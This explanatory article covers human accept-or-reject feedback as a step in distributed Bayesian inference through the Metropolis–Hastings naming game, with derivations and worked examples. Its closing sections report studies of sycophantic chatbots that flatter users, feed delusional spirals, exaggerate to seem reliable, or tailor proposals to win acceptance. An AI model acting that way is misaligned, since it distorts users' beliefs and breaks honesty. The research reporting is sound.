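# Human accept-or-reject feedback as a step in distributed Bayesian inference

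## Background on joint inference, sampling and naming games

Distributed Bayesian inference means drawing one conclusion from evidence that several parties hold separately. For example, a person and an AI system may need to agree on a label for an object when the person sees only its shape and the AI's sensor registers only its colour. They don't share these observations. Instead, the AI proposes a label, and the person either accepts it or keeps the one already in use. Since 2019, researchers around the roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi have developed a theory of such exchanges, under which, if both sides follow certain rules, each label ends up in use for the share of time that the two observations together would justify.

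In this literature, the label is called a *sign*, and a party's private reading of the object ("reddish", "elongated") is called its *percept*. The *speaker* proposes a sign, and the *listener* accepts or rejects it.

### Combining two private observations

Suppose there are two signs, A and B, for two equally common kinds of object. Each sign's *prior*, its probability before anyone looks at the object, is 0.5. The AI's percept is "reddish", which fits 60% of A objects and 20% of B objects. These percentages are *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the percept if a given sign is the right one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the *posterior*, the probability of each sign given the percept. For the AI alone, the posterior for A is 0.75. The person's percept is "elongated", which fits 10% of A objects and 50% of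 B objects, so for the person alone, the posterior for B is about 0.83.

The *joint posterior* is the probability of each sign given both percepts. With s for the sign, x for the AI's percept and y for the person's, it is

P(s | x, y) ∝ P(s) · P(x | s) · P(y | s)

where ∝ means "proportional to", before the rescaling.

| | Sign A | Sign B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of the AI's percept, "reddish" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
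| Likelihood of the person's percept, "elongated" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Product of the three | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Joint posterior | 0.375 | 0.625 |

B comes out ahead, though by less than the person's evidence alone would suggest.

The multiplication assumes that both percepts come from the same object and that, once the sign is known, the colour gives no further information about the shape. *Joint attention*, in which each party knows that the other is attending to the same thing, satisfies the first assumption. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, derive the formula from this assumption and treat the second as an approximation. Because a single object causes both percepts, they are statistically dependent even if the observers have nothing else in common. Where the world falls into categories, the category can account for most of that dependence,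 which makes it a candidate for a shared sign. Some dependence may remain within a category, however. If the reddish objects among the Bs also tended to be elongated, the product would misjudge the evidence for B.

The procedure allows participants to exchange their observations directly, but Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* that full and faithful disclosure is usually impossible. An AI cannot read a person's perceptual state, and a person can make little sense of an AI's internal representations even when they can be inspected.

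### Sampling instead of computing

With two signs and a complete table, the joint posterior takes one line of arithmetic, but realistic problems are larger. When the parties are also learning what each sign means, the labels of different objects depend on one another, and ten objects with three possible signs each already allow 59,049 joint labellings. With continuous unknowns the sums become integrals, which are typically intractable, as Martino and Elvira (2017) explain in *Metropolis Sampling*. The two-party case has a further difficulty that more computing power cannot remove, because the AI has only one row of likelihoods and the person has only the other. Gibbs sampling, a standard method for models of this kind, would need someone with access to both agents' minds at once, so Hagiwara, Kobayashi and colleagues (2019), in *Symbol Emergence as an Interpersonal Multimodal Categorization*,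 ruled it out as an account of how two agents could reach a common sign.

Sampling means producing a sequence of signs in which each appears in proportion to its posterior probability. Counting the signs then gives an estimate of the posterior without anyone having to calculate it directly. The usual tool is a *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. In the exchange between person and AI, the state is the sign the listener currently holds.

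The Metropolis–Hastings method, which Nicolas Metropolis and his colleagues published in 1953 and W. K. Hastings generalised in 1970, builds a Markov chain by repeating two steps. The *proposal* is a candidate state drawn at random from a convenient distribution. The *acceptance* is a random decision whether to move to the candidate or stay at the current state. If the chain stays, the current state is counted again as a sample.

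In the example, the AI proposes signs in proportion to its own posterior, A three times in four and B one time in four. A person who holds A always accepts B, and a person who holds B accepts A one time in five. The probability of switching in one exchange is therefore 0.25 from A to B and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 from B to A. On average, 800 exchanges from a long run include 300 that start with A and 500 that start with B. Of these, 75 switch from A to B (300 × 0.25) and 75 switch from B to A (500 × 0.15), so the shares of 0.375 for A and 0.625 for B stay constant. These shares are the chain's *stationary distribution*, the long-run share of time it spends on each sign. The equality of the two flows is called *detailed balance*. If it holds for every pair of signs, the distribution is stationary. In a chain like this one, which can reach every sign and sometimes stays on the same sign, the shares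 approach that distribution from any starting point.

These shares equal the joint posterior in the table, even though the person never learned the colour and the AI never received the shape. This is because the acceptance probability was one in five, the ratio of the person's two likelihoods (0.1 / 0.5).

A chain that starts at A has a probability of 0.75 of being there after one exchange, 0.60 after two and 0.38 after ten, so the earliest exchanges (the "burn-in") reflect the starting point and are best discarded. Successive states also resemble each other. By Martino and Elvira's formula for effective sample size, 200 exchanges in this example carry as much information as 50 independent draws, which matters when every exchange takes up a person's time. The sign in force when the exchanges stop is only a single draw, so the conclusion comes from how often each sign occurs across the exchanges.

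### The naming game with joint attention

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, describe the exchange as a game with a fixed order of play:

1. Both parties look at the same object and each forms a percept.
2. The speaker proposes a sign for it.
3. The listener accepts the sign or rejects it.
4. The parties update their categories, and their knowledge of what the signs mean, in the light of the outcome.
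5. They swap roles and go on.

People can play this game in any way they like. It becomes the *Metropolis–Hastings naming game* if the speaker samples the sign from its own posterior, the listener accepts by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, and both update by Bayesian inference. The rule uses the *likelihood ratio* r, which is the probability of the listener's percept under the proposed sign divided by its probability under the listener's current sign. The listener accepts with probability min(1, r), so it always accepts if r is at least 1. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, point out that the game remains a valid sampler even if the players never swap roles, which covers the case of an AI that always proposes and a person who always judges.

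The name comes from an older family of games with a different purpose. In Steels (1995), *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary*, one simulated agent points at an object and names it, a second replies with its own expression for what it takes the object to be, and the first confirms or denies. Whether an agent changes a word depends on how often that word has recently led to success. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a simpler version in which each agent keeps an inventory of words. If the hearer already knows the speaker's word, both agents delete all their other words; if not, the hearer adds it. The population eventually agrees on one word, and any word will do because nothing about the object favours one over another. In the two-sign example, permanent agreement on A would be a complete success in Baronchelli's game but a mistake as inference,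 because A's probability given the evidence is only 0.375.

Signalling games, which go back to the philosopher David Lewis, use reward. In the simplest version, which *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) lays out, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a message, a receiver acts on it, and both earn 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it does not. Each reward makes the choices that led to it more likely next time. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes similar games in which the receiver picks an object out of several candidates, and a reward for the right pick trains both networks. Such rewards produce coordination, but the sender and receiver can still have quite different private interpretations of the signals. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) studies this possibility with a sender and a receiver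 that live in separate environments and share only the signal and the reward. The naming game with joint attention has no reward step. Both agents attend to the same object from the start, and the listener accepts or rejects a proposal based on its own percept.

### From simulated agents to people

Hagiwara and colleagues arrived at the idea by starting from existing models in which a robot combined vision and touch through one internal category. They split such a model between two agents and turned the internal category into a word that passes between them. In their experiment, two cameras viewed ten household objects from different angles. After 300 rounds, the agents' words agreed with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.57 when the listener adopted every proposal, a comparison now known as the *always-accept control*, and 0.01 without communication. However,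 the agents' private categories already matched closely without communication, as one would expect when two cameras see much the same thing. The experiment was therefore a better test of whether agents can agree on words than of whether they can pool evidence.

Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues generalised the game, proved that it is a Metropolis–Hastings sampler for the combined model of both agents, and tested it on a task where pooling the agents' information could help more. One agent saw 10,000 handwritten digits upright, and the other saw them rotated by 45 degrees. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) measures how well two groupings of the same items match, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means a perfect match. Compared with the true digit labels, both agents scored 0.78 in the game. They scored 0.65 and 0.68 without communication, and 0.68 and 0.65 in a control where they accepted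 every proposal. A central sampler with access to both agents' percepts scored 0.81, so exchanging only signs achieved most of the gain from full access.

Furukawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Symbol Emergence as Inter-personal Categorization with Head-to-head Latent Word*, reversed the model so that the word depends on the percepts. Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game*, extended the game to more than two agents. Researchers then ran tests with people, first between two people and then between a person and an AI. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa caution that their simulations do not establish convergence in general for games in which the agents keep adapting.

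### The human verdict as evidence

AI developers usually treat a person's accept or reject as a correct label or as a reward. Okumura and colleagues (2025) describe supervised learning as pushing the AI's posterior towards a target, the person's posterior. The person's view of the object then limits how well the AI can do. In the example, the target would be 0.83 for B, and the colour would be useful only for predicting what the person will say.

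Treating acceptance as a reward causes another problem. The person in the example never refuses B, so an AI that maximised acceptances could propose B every time. The chain would then stay at B permanently, even though A has a probability of more than a third given the joint evidence.

If we treat the exchange as joint inference, the human's verdict is evidence from one party. The human rejects A at random, with a probability that reflects how badly A fits the shape, so a rejection does not mean that A is wrong. The colour already influences how often the AI proposes A. The target is the joint posterior, and neither party's opinion is the standard for the other.

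This reading depends heavily on how the person judges. If the person in the example accepted A half the time instead of one time in five, and nothing else changed, the chain would spend 60% of its time on A, and the same two observations would appear to support the opposite conclusion. Which human judgments make it valid to read acceptance and rejection as steps in a joint inference?

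## Deriving the accept-or-reject step

A short calculation, starting from a model of how the two percepts arise, gives the acceptance probability that would make the exchange sample from the joint posterior. The listener can apply the resulting rule alone.

### The shared model

The model starts from the quantities already introduced: a sign s with prior P(s), and the likelihoods P(x | s) and P(y | s) of the AI's and the person's percepts. It adds one layer, in which each percept determines how probable that party's raw observation is, such as the pixel values of an image. With u for the AI's observation and v for the person's, the whole model is

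P(s, x, y, u, v) = P(s) · P(x | s) · P(y | s) · P(u | x) · P(v | y)

The formula describes how observations come about, from sign to percept to observation. Inference runs in the opposite direction, as when people look at an object first and name it afterwards.

Researchers have filled in this template differently. In the version of Okumura and colleagues (2023), a percept is one of a few private categories, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over colours. The likelihood P(y | s) is then a table entry giving the share of objects called s that this person would put in category y. In the version of Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, a percept is a point in a 12-dimensional space, each sign has its own Gaussian distribution there, and a neural network generates the image from the point. The derivation below works for both versions because it uses only how the formula splits into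 factors.

Once the percepts are fixed, the factors for u and v no longer matter, because they do not contain s. That leaves the joint posterior from the introduction, P(s | x, y) ∝ P(s) · P(x | s) · P(y | s). (What happens when the parties revise their percepts as they go is a separate question, for a later section.)

### How the speaker's terms cancel

Write π(s) for the joint posterior, q(s) for the probability that the AI proposes s, and α(s → s′) for the probability that a person who holds s accepts s′. Detailed balance requires

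π(s) · q(s′) · α(s → s′) = π(s′) · q(s) · α(s′ → s)

Each side multiplies the share of time spent on one sign by the chance that the AI proposes the other and the chance that the person accepts it. Rearranging gives

α(s → s′) / α(s′ → s) = R, where R = [π(s′) · q(s)] / [π(s) · q(s′)]

So detailed balance fixes only the ratio of the two acceptance probabilities. The Metropolis–Hastings rule makes the larger of them 1, which gives α(s → s′) = min(1, R). Other rules have the same ratio, and a later section compares them.

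The AI samples its proposals from its own posterior, so q(s) ∝ P(s) · P(x | s). Substituting this and the joint posterior into R gives

R = [P(s′) · P(x | s′) · P(y | s′) · P(s) · P(x | s)] / [P(s) · P(x | s) · P(y | s) · P(s′) · P(x | s′)]

Both priors and both of the AI's likelihoods appear once above the line and once below it. They cancel, leaving

R = P(y | s′) / P(y | s) = r

This is the likelihood ratio the listener uses, and it contains only the listener's own likelihoods. The constants that would make π and q sum to one also cancel, so nobody has to sum probabilities over all possible signs.

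Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues derive the same result in a way that shows where the assumptions enter. They write the joint posterior as the speaker's posterior multiplied by the probability of the listener's percept given both the sign and the speaker's percept. The speaker's posterior cancels, leaving P(y | s′, x) / P(y | s, x). The person, as listener, cannot calculate this ratio without knowing the AI's percept, x. The last step removes x by assuming that, once the sign is known, the AI's percept gives no further information about the person's. If that assumption is false, the listener's simple ratio is incorrect.

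The cancellation works because the AI conveys its evidence to the person by proposing signs that fit its percept well more often. The joint posterior is proportional to q(s) · P(y | s), so the person's decision has to supply only P(y | s). In each exchange, the AI sends one sign and the person answers yes or no.

### The three-sign example

For the rest of the calculations, suppose again that the AI's percept is "reddish" and the person's is "elongated", but that there are three equally common signs.

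| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the AI's percept | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of the person's percept | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Joint posterior | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |

Alone, the AI would favour A with probability 0.6, and the person would favour B with probability 0.6. Their combined evidence favours B.

The AI proposes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A person who holds A or C accepts any proposal, because no sign fits the shape worse than the one they have. A person who holds B accepts a proposal of A or C with probability 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3. They therefore move to A with probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, move to C with probability 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.033, and keep B with the remaining probability of 0.767.

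| Sign before the exchange | A afterwards | B afterwards | C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.033 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Detailed balance holds for each pair:

- A and B: 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.5625 × 0.2 = 0.1125
- A and C: 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.0625 × 0.6 = 0.0375
- B and C: 0.5625 × 0.0333 = 0.0625 × 0.3 = 0.01875

A person who starts with A holds B with probability 0.30 after one exchange, 0.44 after two and 0.55 after five. The long-run probability is 0.5625.

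If the AI instead proposed each sign a third of the time, its likelihoods would not cancel. The correct probability of accepting A in place of B would be 0.12 / 0.18, or two in three, and the person could calculate it only by learning those likelihoods.

Over many rounds, though, the AI could learn the ratio of the person's likelihoods by counting how often the person gives up B for A, which happens for one proposal in three. It still would not know that the person saw an elongated shape.

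#### Swapping roles

When the person speaks, they propose A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the AI compares its own likelihoods. An AI that holds A accepts B half the time (0.3 / 0.6) and C one time in six (0.1 / 0.6). The probability of moving from A to B is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and from B to A it is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Both probabilities are the same as before, so the flows between A and B still balance at 0.1125. The flows also balance between A and C, at 0.0125, and between B and C, at 0.0375. The target stays the same because the two likelihoods enter the joint posterior in the same way.

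Only the listener's stored sign changes in an exchange. If the parties take turns listening, each party's stored sign follows the joint posterior in the long run. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa point out that the guarantee covers the listener's update, with the evidence held fixed, and does not establish that the two stored signs agree. In the example, the speaker draws a fresh sign each time instead of repeating its stored one, so the two stored signs vary independently and match only 46% of the time (0.375² + 0.5625² + 0.0625²). This rate is consistent with correct sampling, because the evidence gives B a probability of little more than half.

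### One object and one prior

Joint attention fails if the AI's camera points at one object while the person looks at the one beside it. The colour is then not evidence about the person's object, so the correct posterior for that object is the person's own: 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. But the exchange would still settle at 0.375, 0.5625 and 0.0625.

The percepts may barely indicate whether the two parties are attending to the same object. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa compare the probability of a pair of percepts if one object caused both with the probability if two unrelated objects did. In the example, these probabilities are 0.107 and 0.111, so "reddish" and "elongated" are almost no evidence either way. Their theory assumes a common object and does not explain how two parties come to know they are attending to the same thing. Okumura and colleagues (2025) list perfect joint attention among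 the limitations of their experiment, because people in ordinary interactions can fail to attend to the same thing.

The parties also need the same prior, and it must enter the calculation only once. The proposals already include it, so the person has to compare likelihoods, meaning how well each sign predicts what they see. If they instead judged which sign is more probable given what they see, they would count the prior twice.

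Furukawa and colleagues have the listener compare posteriors. This is correct in their model, where the sign depends on the percepts and the product of the two parties' posteriors defines the joint distribution. In the model used here, it gives the correct joint posterior only if the prior is uniform. If A had a prior of 0.5 and B and C had 0.25 each, the correct joint posterior would be 0.545 for A and 0.409 for B, but comparing posteriors would give 0.706 and 0.265.

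Different priors cause a stranger problem, in which each party's stored sign follows the other party's prior. Suppose the AI gives the three signs equal priors, while the person gives A a prior of 0.5. When the AI speaks, its prior shapes the proposals and the person's prior has no effect, so the person's stored sign is most often B, with a share of 0.5625. When the person speaks, their prior shapes the proposals, and the AI's stored sign is most often A, with a share of 0.545.

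### Shared evidence counts twice

The remaining assumption is that the percepts are independent once the sign is known. Shared lighting can break this assumption. Suppose the person now sees the colour as well as the shape, and a warm lamp can make objects look redder than they are. The person and the AI see the object under the same light, so if the lamp misleads one of them, it misleads both, and the person's impression of red adds nothing to the AI's.

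The correct joint posterior is therefore unchanged, with 0.375 for A and 0.5625 for B. But a person who judges by everything they see has likelihoods in the proportions 0.12, 0.18 and 0.02. These include the colour, and so do the AI's proposals.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, from the AI's proposals | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Colour and shape, from the person's decisions | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
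| Result of the exchange | 0.5625 | 0.4219 | 0.0156 |
| Correct joint posterior | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |

Counting the colour twice makes A the leading sign. Both sides followed the rules and the chain satisfies detailed balance, but with respect to the wrong target distribution.

Disclosure meant to help can cause the same error. If the AI says "it looks reddish to me" and the person takes this into account when judging its proposals, the colour again counts twice and the result for A is again 0.5625. A person who learns the AI's percept should either ignore it when accepting or rejecting proposals, or stop the exchange and work out the answer directly.

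Engineers meet this error when networked sensors pool their estimates. *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) gives the exact correction for two agents, which is to multiply their posteriors and divide by the posterior based on their common information. In the lamp example, the common information is the colour, so dividing by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 removes the extra copy and restores the correct answer. If the parties share only a prior, the rule divides by that prior so that it counts once.

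The division requires knowing the common information. According to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), exact methods track where each piece of information came from, and networks that fail to account for common information end up with overconfident, incorrect beliefs, a failure known as "rumour propagation". A person has no such record for a visual impression, and probably could not separate the part due to the lamp.

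In the experiments with people, the two sides shared evidence. Okumura and colleagues (2023) showed both participants the same images. In the human–AI experiment of Okumura and colleagues (2025), the person saw each object's lightness, size and notch angle, while the AI received its lightness and two other colour values. Both sides therefore received lightness, but their model treats the two copies as independent given the sign.

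They judged how well the exchange pooled the evidence by comparing the resulting signs with a joint posterior calculated from both sets of observations. That posterior comes from the same model, so it also counts lightness twice, and a close match cannot reveal the error. Their other measure compares the groupings with the true categories and does not depend on the model in this way.

### What ignoring dependence within a category costs

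Even if the parties share no lamp or sensor, their percepts can still be dependent within a category. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa assume that the percepts are independent given the *object*, but a sign identifies only the object's category.

In the running example, 30% of B objects look reddish to the AI and 60% look elongated to the person. If the two properties are independent among B objects, 18% of B objects have both. But the percentages are also compatible with every reddish B being elongated, which would raise the joint posterior for B from 0.5625 to 0.68, or with no reddish B being elongated, which would make B impossible. Neither party can tell from its own likelihoods which case holds, because each sees only one of the two properties.

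Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa measure the average loss by the *conditional mutual information* I(x; y | s), which is how much one percept reveals about the other when the category is already known. It is zero if the percepts are independent within every category. They show that it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the exact model and the simplified one. Because it is an average over objects, it does not limit the error for any particular pair of percepts, which can be as large as in the case where B turns out to be impossible.

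They also give a formula for a special case, a simulated world in which each object is a point in three-dimensional space and each agent sees a flat, noisy projection of it:

I(x; y | s) = −½ log det(I − k⁴ C Cᵀ)

On the right-hand side, I is the identity matrix, and the matrix C describes how much the two projections overlap. The number k is the variance of objects within a category divided by the sum of that variance and the sensor noise variance. In their main experiment, the two variances are equal, so k is 0.5 and the formula gives a loss between 0.05 and 0.09 bits, depending on the angle between the projections. Learning an object's category outright would provide 1.85 bits in this world, so the simplification loses little information.

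The loss grows quickly as the sensors improve. In another simulated setting, with twice the spread within categories and half the noise, the formula gives between 1.1 and 2.2 bits. Sensor noise is independent between the two agents and hides the peculiarities of individual objects. With less noise, both agents pick up the same peculiarities, so treating their percepts as independent becomes a worse approximation even though each agent is better informed.

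At the main setting, a reference calculation that used both observations, the true parameters of the world and the dependence within categories recovered the categories with an ARI of 0.992. The naming game scored 0.916, and a central sampler that used both observations and the simplified model scored 0.908. Since the dependence is weak at this setting, the gap probably comes mostly from having to learn the categories, which the reference calculation did not require. In this simulated world, the researchers tested learning from independent starting points only at the main setting, so they have no comparable result for strong dependence.

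## How the AI must choose what it proposes

The AI's likelihoods cancelled out of the acceptance ratio because the AI drew its signs from its own posterior. A real system may choose signs differently, such as by always offering its best guess or by favouring signs the person seems likely to accept. If the person keeps using the same acceptance rule, the exchange then settles on a different distribution.

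### The proposals become part of the conclusion

Suppose the AI proposes signs from a fixed distribution Q, which may differ from its posterior q. "Fixed" means that Q does not depend on the sign the person currently holds. A person who follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule moves from s to s′ with probability Q(s′) · min(1, P(y | s′) / P(y | s)). If the share of time on each sign is proportional to Q(s) · P(y | s), the flow from s to s′ is proportional to

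Q(s) · P(y | s) · Q(s′) · min(1, P(y | s′) / P(y | s)) = Q(s) · Q(s′) · min(P(y | s), P(y | s′))

Swapping s and s′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so detailed balance holds and the stationary distribution is

long-run share of s ∝ Q(s) · P(y | s)

The AI's proposal distribution Q(s) supplies the first factor, and the person's decisions supply the second. Their product equals the joint posterior only if the AI samples from its own posterior, so that Q(s) ∝ P(s) · P(x | s), at least for the signs that the person's percept does not rule out.

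That posterior must also be accurate. If the AI has learned the wrong likelihoods for "reddish", the error passes into the result, and the person cannot correct it because they judge only the shape.

The table applies the formula to the three-sign example, in which the person's likelihoods are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The last column gives the long-run share of proposals that the person accepts, including proposals of the sign they already hold.

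| How the AI proposes | Q for A, B, C | Result for A, B, C | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from its posterior (correct) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.375, 0.5625, 0.0625 | 74% |
| Proposes all signs equally often | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 73% |
| Squares its probabilities | 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 | 0.5625, 0.422, 0.016 | 77% |
| Always proposes its favourite | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 100% |
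| Tailors proposals to the person's view | 0.375, 0.5625, 0.0625 | 0.176, 0.794, 0.029 | 77% |
| Opposes the person's view | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 83% |

The acceptance rate is a poor guide to whether the AI is proposing correctly. Four of the five faulty methods have higher acceptance rates than the correct one, so a developer who tuned the AI to raise the rate would prefer them.

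### Favourites, sharpened probabilities and missing signs

If the AI always proposes A, the person eventually settles on A permanently. A person who starts at B accepts A one time in three, so they take three exchanges on average to switch, and they stay at A because the AI never proposes anything else. Their evidence affects how long the switch takes but not the outcome. Always offering the single best answer is the worst case here, although it is a natural design for an assistant.

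Squaring the AI's probabilities is a milder version of the same fault. It counts the colour twice, so the result is the same as in the earlier case where a lamp misled both parties, with A replacing B as the leading sign. A language model's *temperature* setting, T, can have this effect because it raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, and as T approaches zero the model always proposes the most probable sign. In the example, A overtakes B once the temperature falls below about 0.63. High temperatures cause the opposite error by flattening the proposals. When all signs are equally likely to be proposed, the result is the person's own posterior, with no contribution from the colour.

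A sign that the AI never proposes cannot be accepted. Many systems deliberately drop unlikely outputs. *Nucleus sampling*, for example, keeps only the most probable options whose probabilities together reach a set total. With a total of 0.9, the AI in the example would keep A and B and drop C. The resulting error is small when C's joint posterior is 0.0625. But suppose the person instead saw something that fits 90% of C objects and only 1% of A or B objects. The joint posterior for C would be 0.91, and the exchange would still give it a long-run share of zero. A person who started at C would leave it after about 90 exchanges and could never return.

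If the AI knows how its proposals differed from its posterior, it can undo the distortion by multiplying each sign's recorded share by q(s) / Q(s) and rescaling. For the squared probabilities, this means dividing the shares by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rescaling, which restores 0.375, 0.5625 and 0.0625. The correction cannot recover a missing sign, because its recorded share is zero.

### Proposals that anticipate the person's view

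An AI that has learned a person's likelihoods from their decisions may use them to choose proposals that the person tends to accept. If it multiplies its own posterior by these likelihoods, it proposes A, B and C with probabilities 0.375, 0.5625 and 0.0625. The person then judges the proposals by the same likelihoods, so the likelihoods count twice and B's share rises from 0.5625 to 0.794.

These proposals already follow the correct joint posterior, so the result would be right if the person accepted everything. The error arises because the AI and the person both apply the same evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and Sicilia, 2025) is a framework for measuring sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they already believe. It points out that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, so an AI that moves towards the user may be reasoning correctly. In the naming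 game, however, the AI has to keep that evidence out of its proposals, because the person's decisions will add it.

Deliberately opposing the person does not solve the problem, because an AI that divides its posterior by the person's likelihoods cancels their evidence completely. The result is the AI's own posterior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Repeating the person's current sign does less harm. If the AI did this half the time and sampled from its posterior the other half, the shares would stay correct, but the exchange would take twice as long. The person in the example compares each proposal with a fixed percept, so hearing their own sign again gives them no new information. People who talk to chatbots may take agreement as new evidence, and several studies from 2026 examine the effects.

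#### Flattering chatbots and Bayesian users

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate a user who is unsure which of two hypotheses is true. In each round, the user voices an opinion drawn at random from their current belief. The chatbot then samples two pieces of data, each of which favours the true hypothesis with probability 0.6, and reports on one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. The user assumes that every report is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule, so each claim changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. Twelve more claims for one hypothesis than for the other are enough for 99% confidence.

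The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false hypothesis. This was very rare with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. A chatbot that made random claims at the same rate did less damage, because its errors did not follow the user's opinions.

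Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. A chatbot limited to true data still misled users by choosing which data to report. Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them, and estimated how often it did, still fared worse than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, the flattery was easier to detect. The researchers chose the model's settings for convenience, so these rates are not forecasts for real conversations.

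Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a related result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a user states a hypothesis sampled from the user's current belief, and the chatbot generates data as if that hypothesis were true. Averaged over the possible hypotheses and data, the user's belief after the update equals their belief before it. For example, suppose a user gives the first of two hypotheses a probability of 0.6, and each item of data favours the hypothesis that generated it 60% of the time. The next item favours the first hypothesis with probability 0.52, which raises the user's belief in it to 0.69. Otherwise, the belief falls to 0.5. The average is still 0.6, so the user has learned nothing about the world. Yet if the process continues, six in ten users become almost certain of the first hypothesis and four in ten of the second, whichever is true.

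In a test of the idea, 557 people had to discover a rule behind three-number sequences. The first sequence was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and GPT-5.1 gave them further sequences.

| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Mean change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
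| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour, no instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between confirming and contradicting sequences, but they were clearly much higher with random sequences than with default ones. Random sequences did best, and they were the only ones in the table chosen without regard to the participant's guess. This fits the calculation above, in which opposing the person distorts the result, as flattering them does. More people dropped out before the final confidence rating with random sequences than with confirming ones (16.1% against 1.8%), so the confidence figures are less reliable than the discovery rates.

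In practice, advice can be sycophantic and still useful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chat. A chatbot instructed to be more flattering weakened this convergence, but it did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

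Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it, which resembles dividing out a known distortion in Q. This explanation also accounts for why convergence was weaker when flattery exceeded what users were used to. Their participants received facts and counterarguments along with the flattery, whereas the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's proof supplies only data generated from the user's own hypothesis.

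In long conversations, a chatbot also differs from the speaker in the naming game. If it continues from its earlier statements instead of starting afresh each time, its repetitions are not separate draws. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had delusional episodes. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one without influence from chatbot to user. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. The figures may not carry over to ordinary users, because the participants came largely from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Patterns over time also cannot establish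 causes.

#### Flattery without a reward for agreement

Never rewarding agreement may not be enough to prevent flattering proposals, as Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*. In their model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable on a user's topic as it does in advertisements. A reliable source has strong evidence, so its answers tend to depart further from what the user expected. A less reliable AI can imitate this by exaggerating, as in the sharpened proposals above. In their numerical example, the company's best policy without checks multiplies each departure from the user's prior view by 1.8. If the user checks a quarter of all answers regardless of content, the factor falls to 1.19.

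The direction changes if users check surprising answers more often, because answers close to the user's view then attract less scrutiny. In the same example, the AI now does best by moving about 85% of its assessments towards that view. No pattern of checking in the model makes honest reporting the best policy. A Metropolis–Hastings listener is also more likely to accept signs that fit their percept well, so an AI that tried to avoid rejection would have a reason to anticipate the listener's view, even if no one rewarded it for agreeing.

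### Proposals in whole sentences

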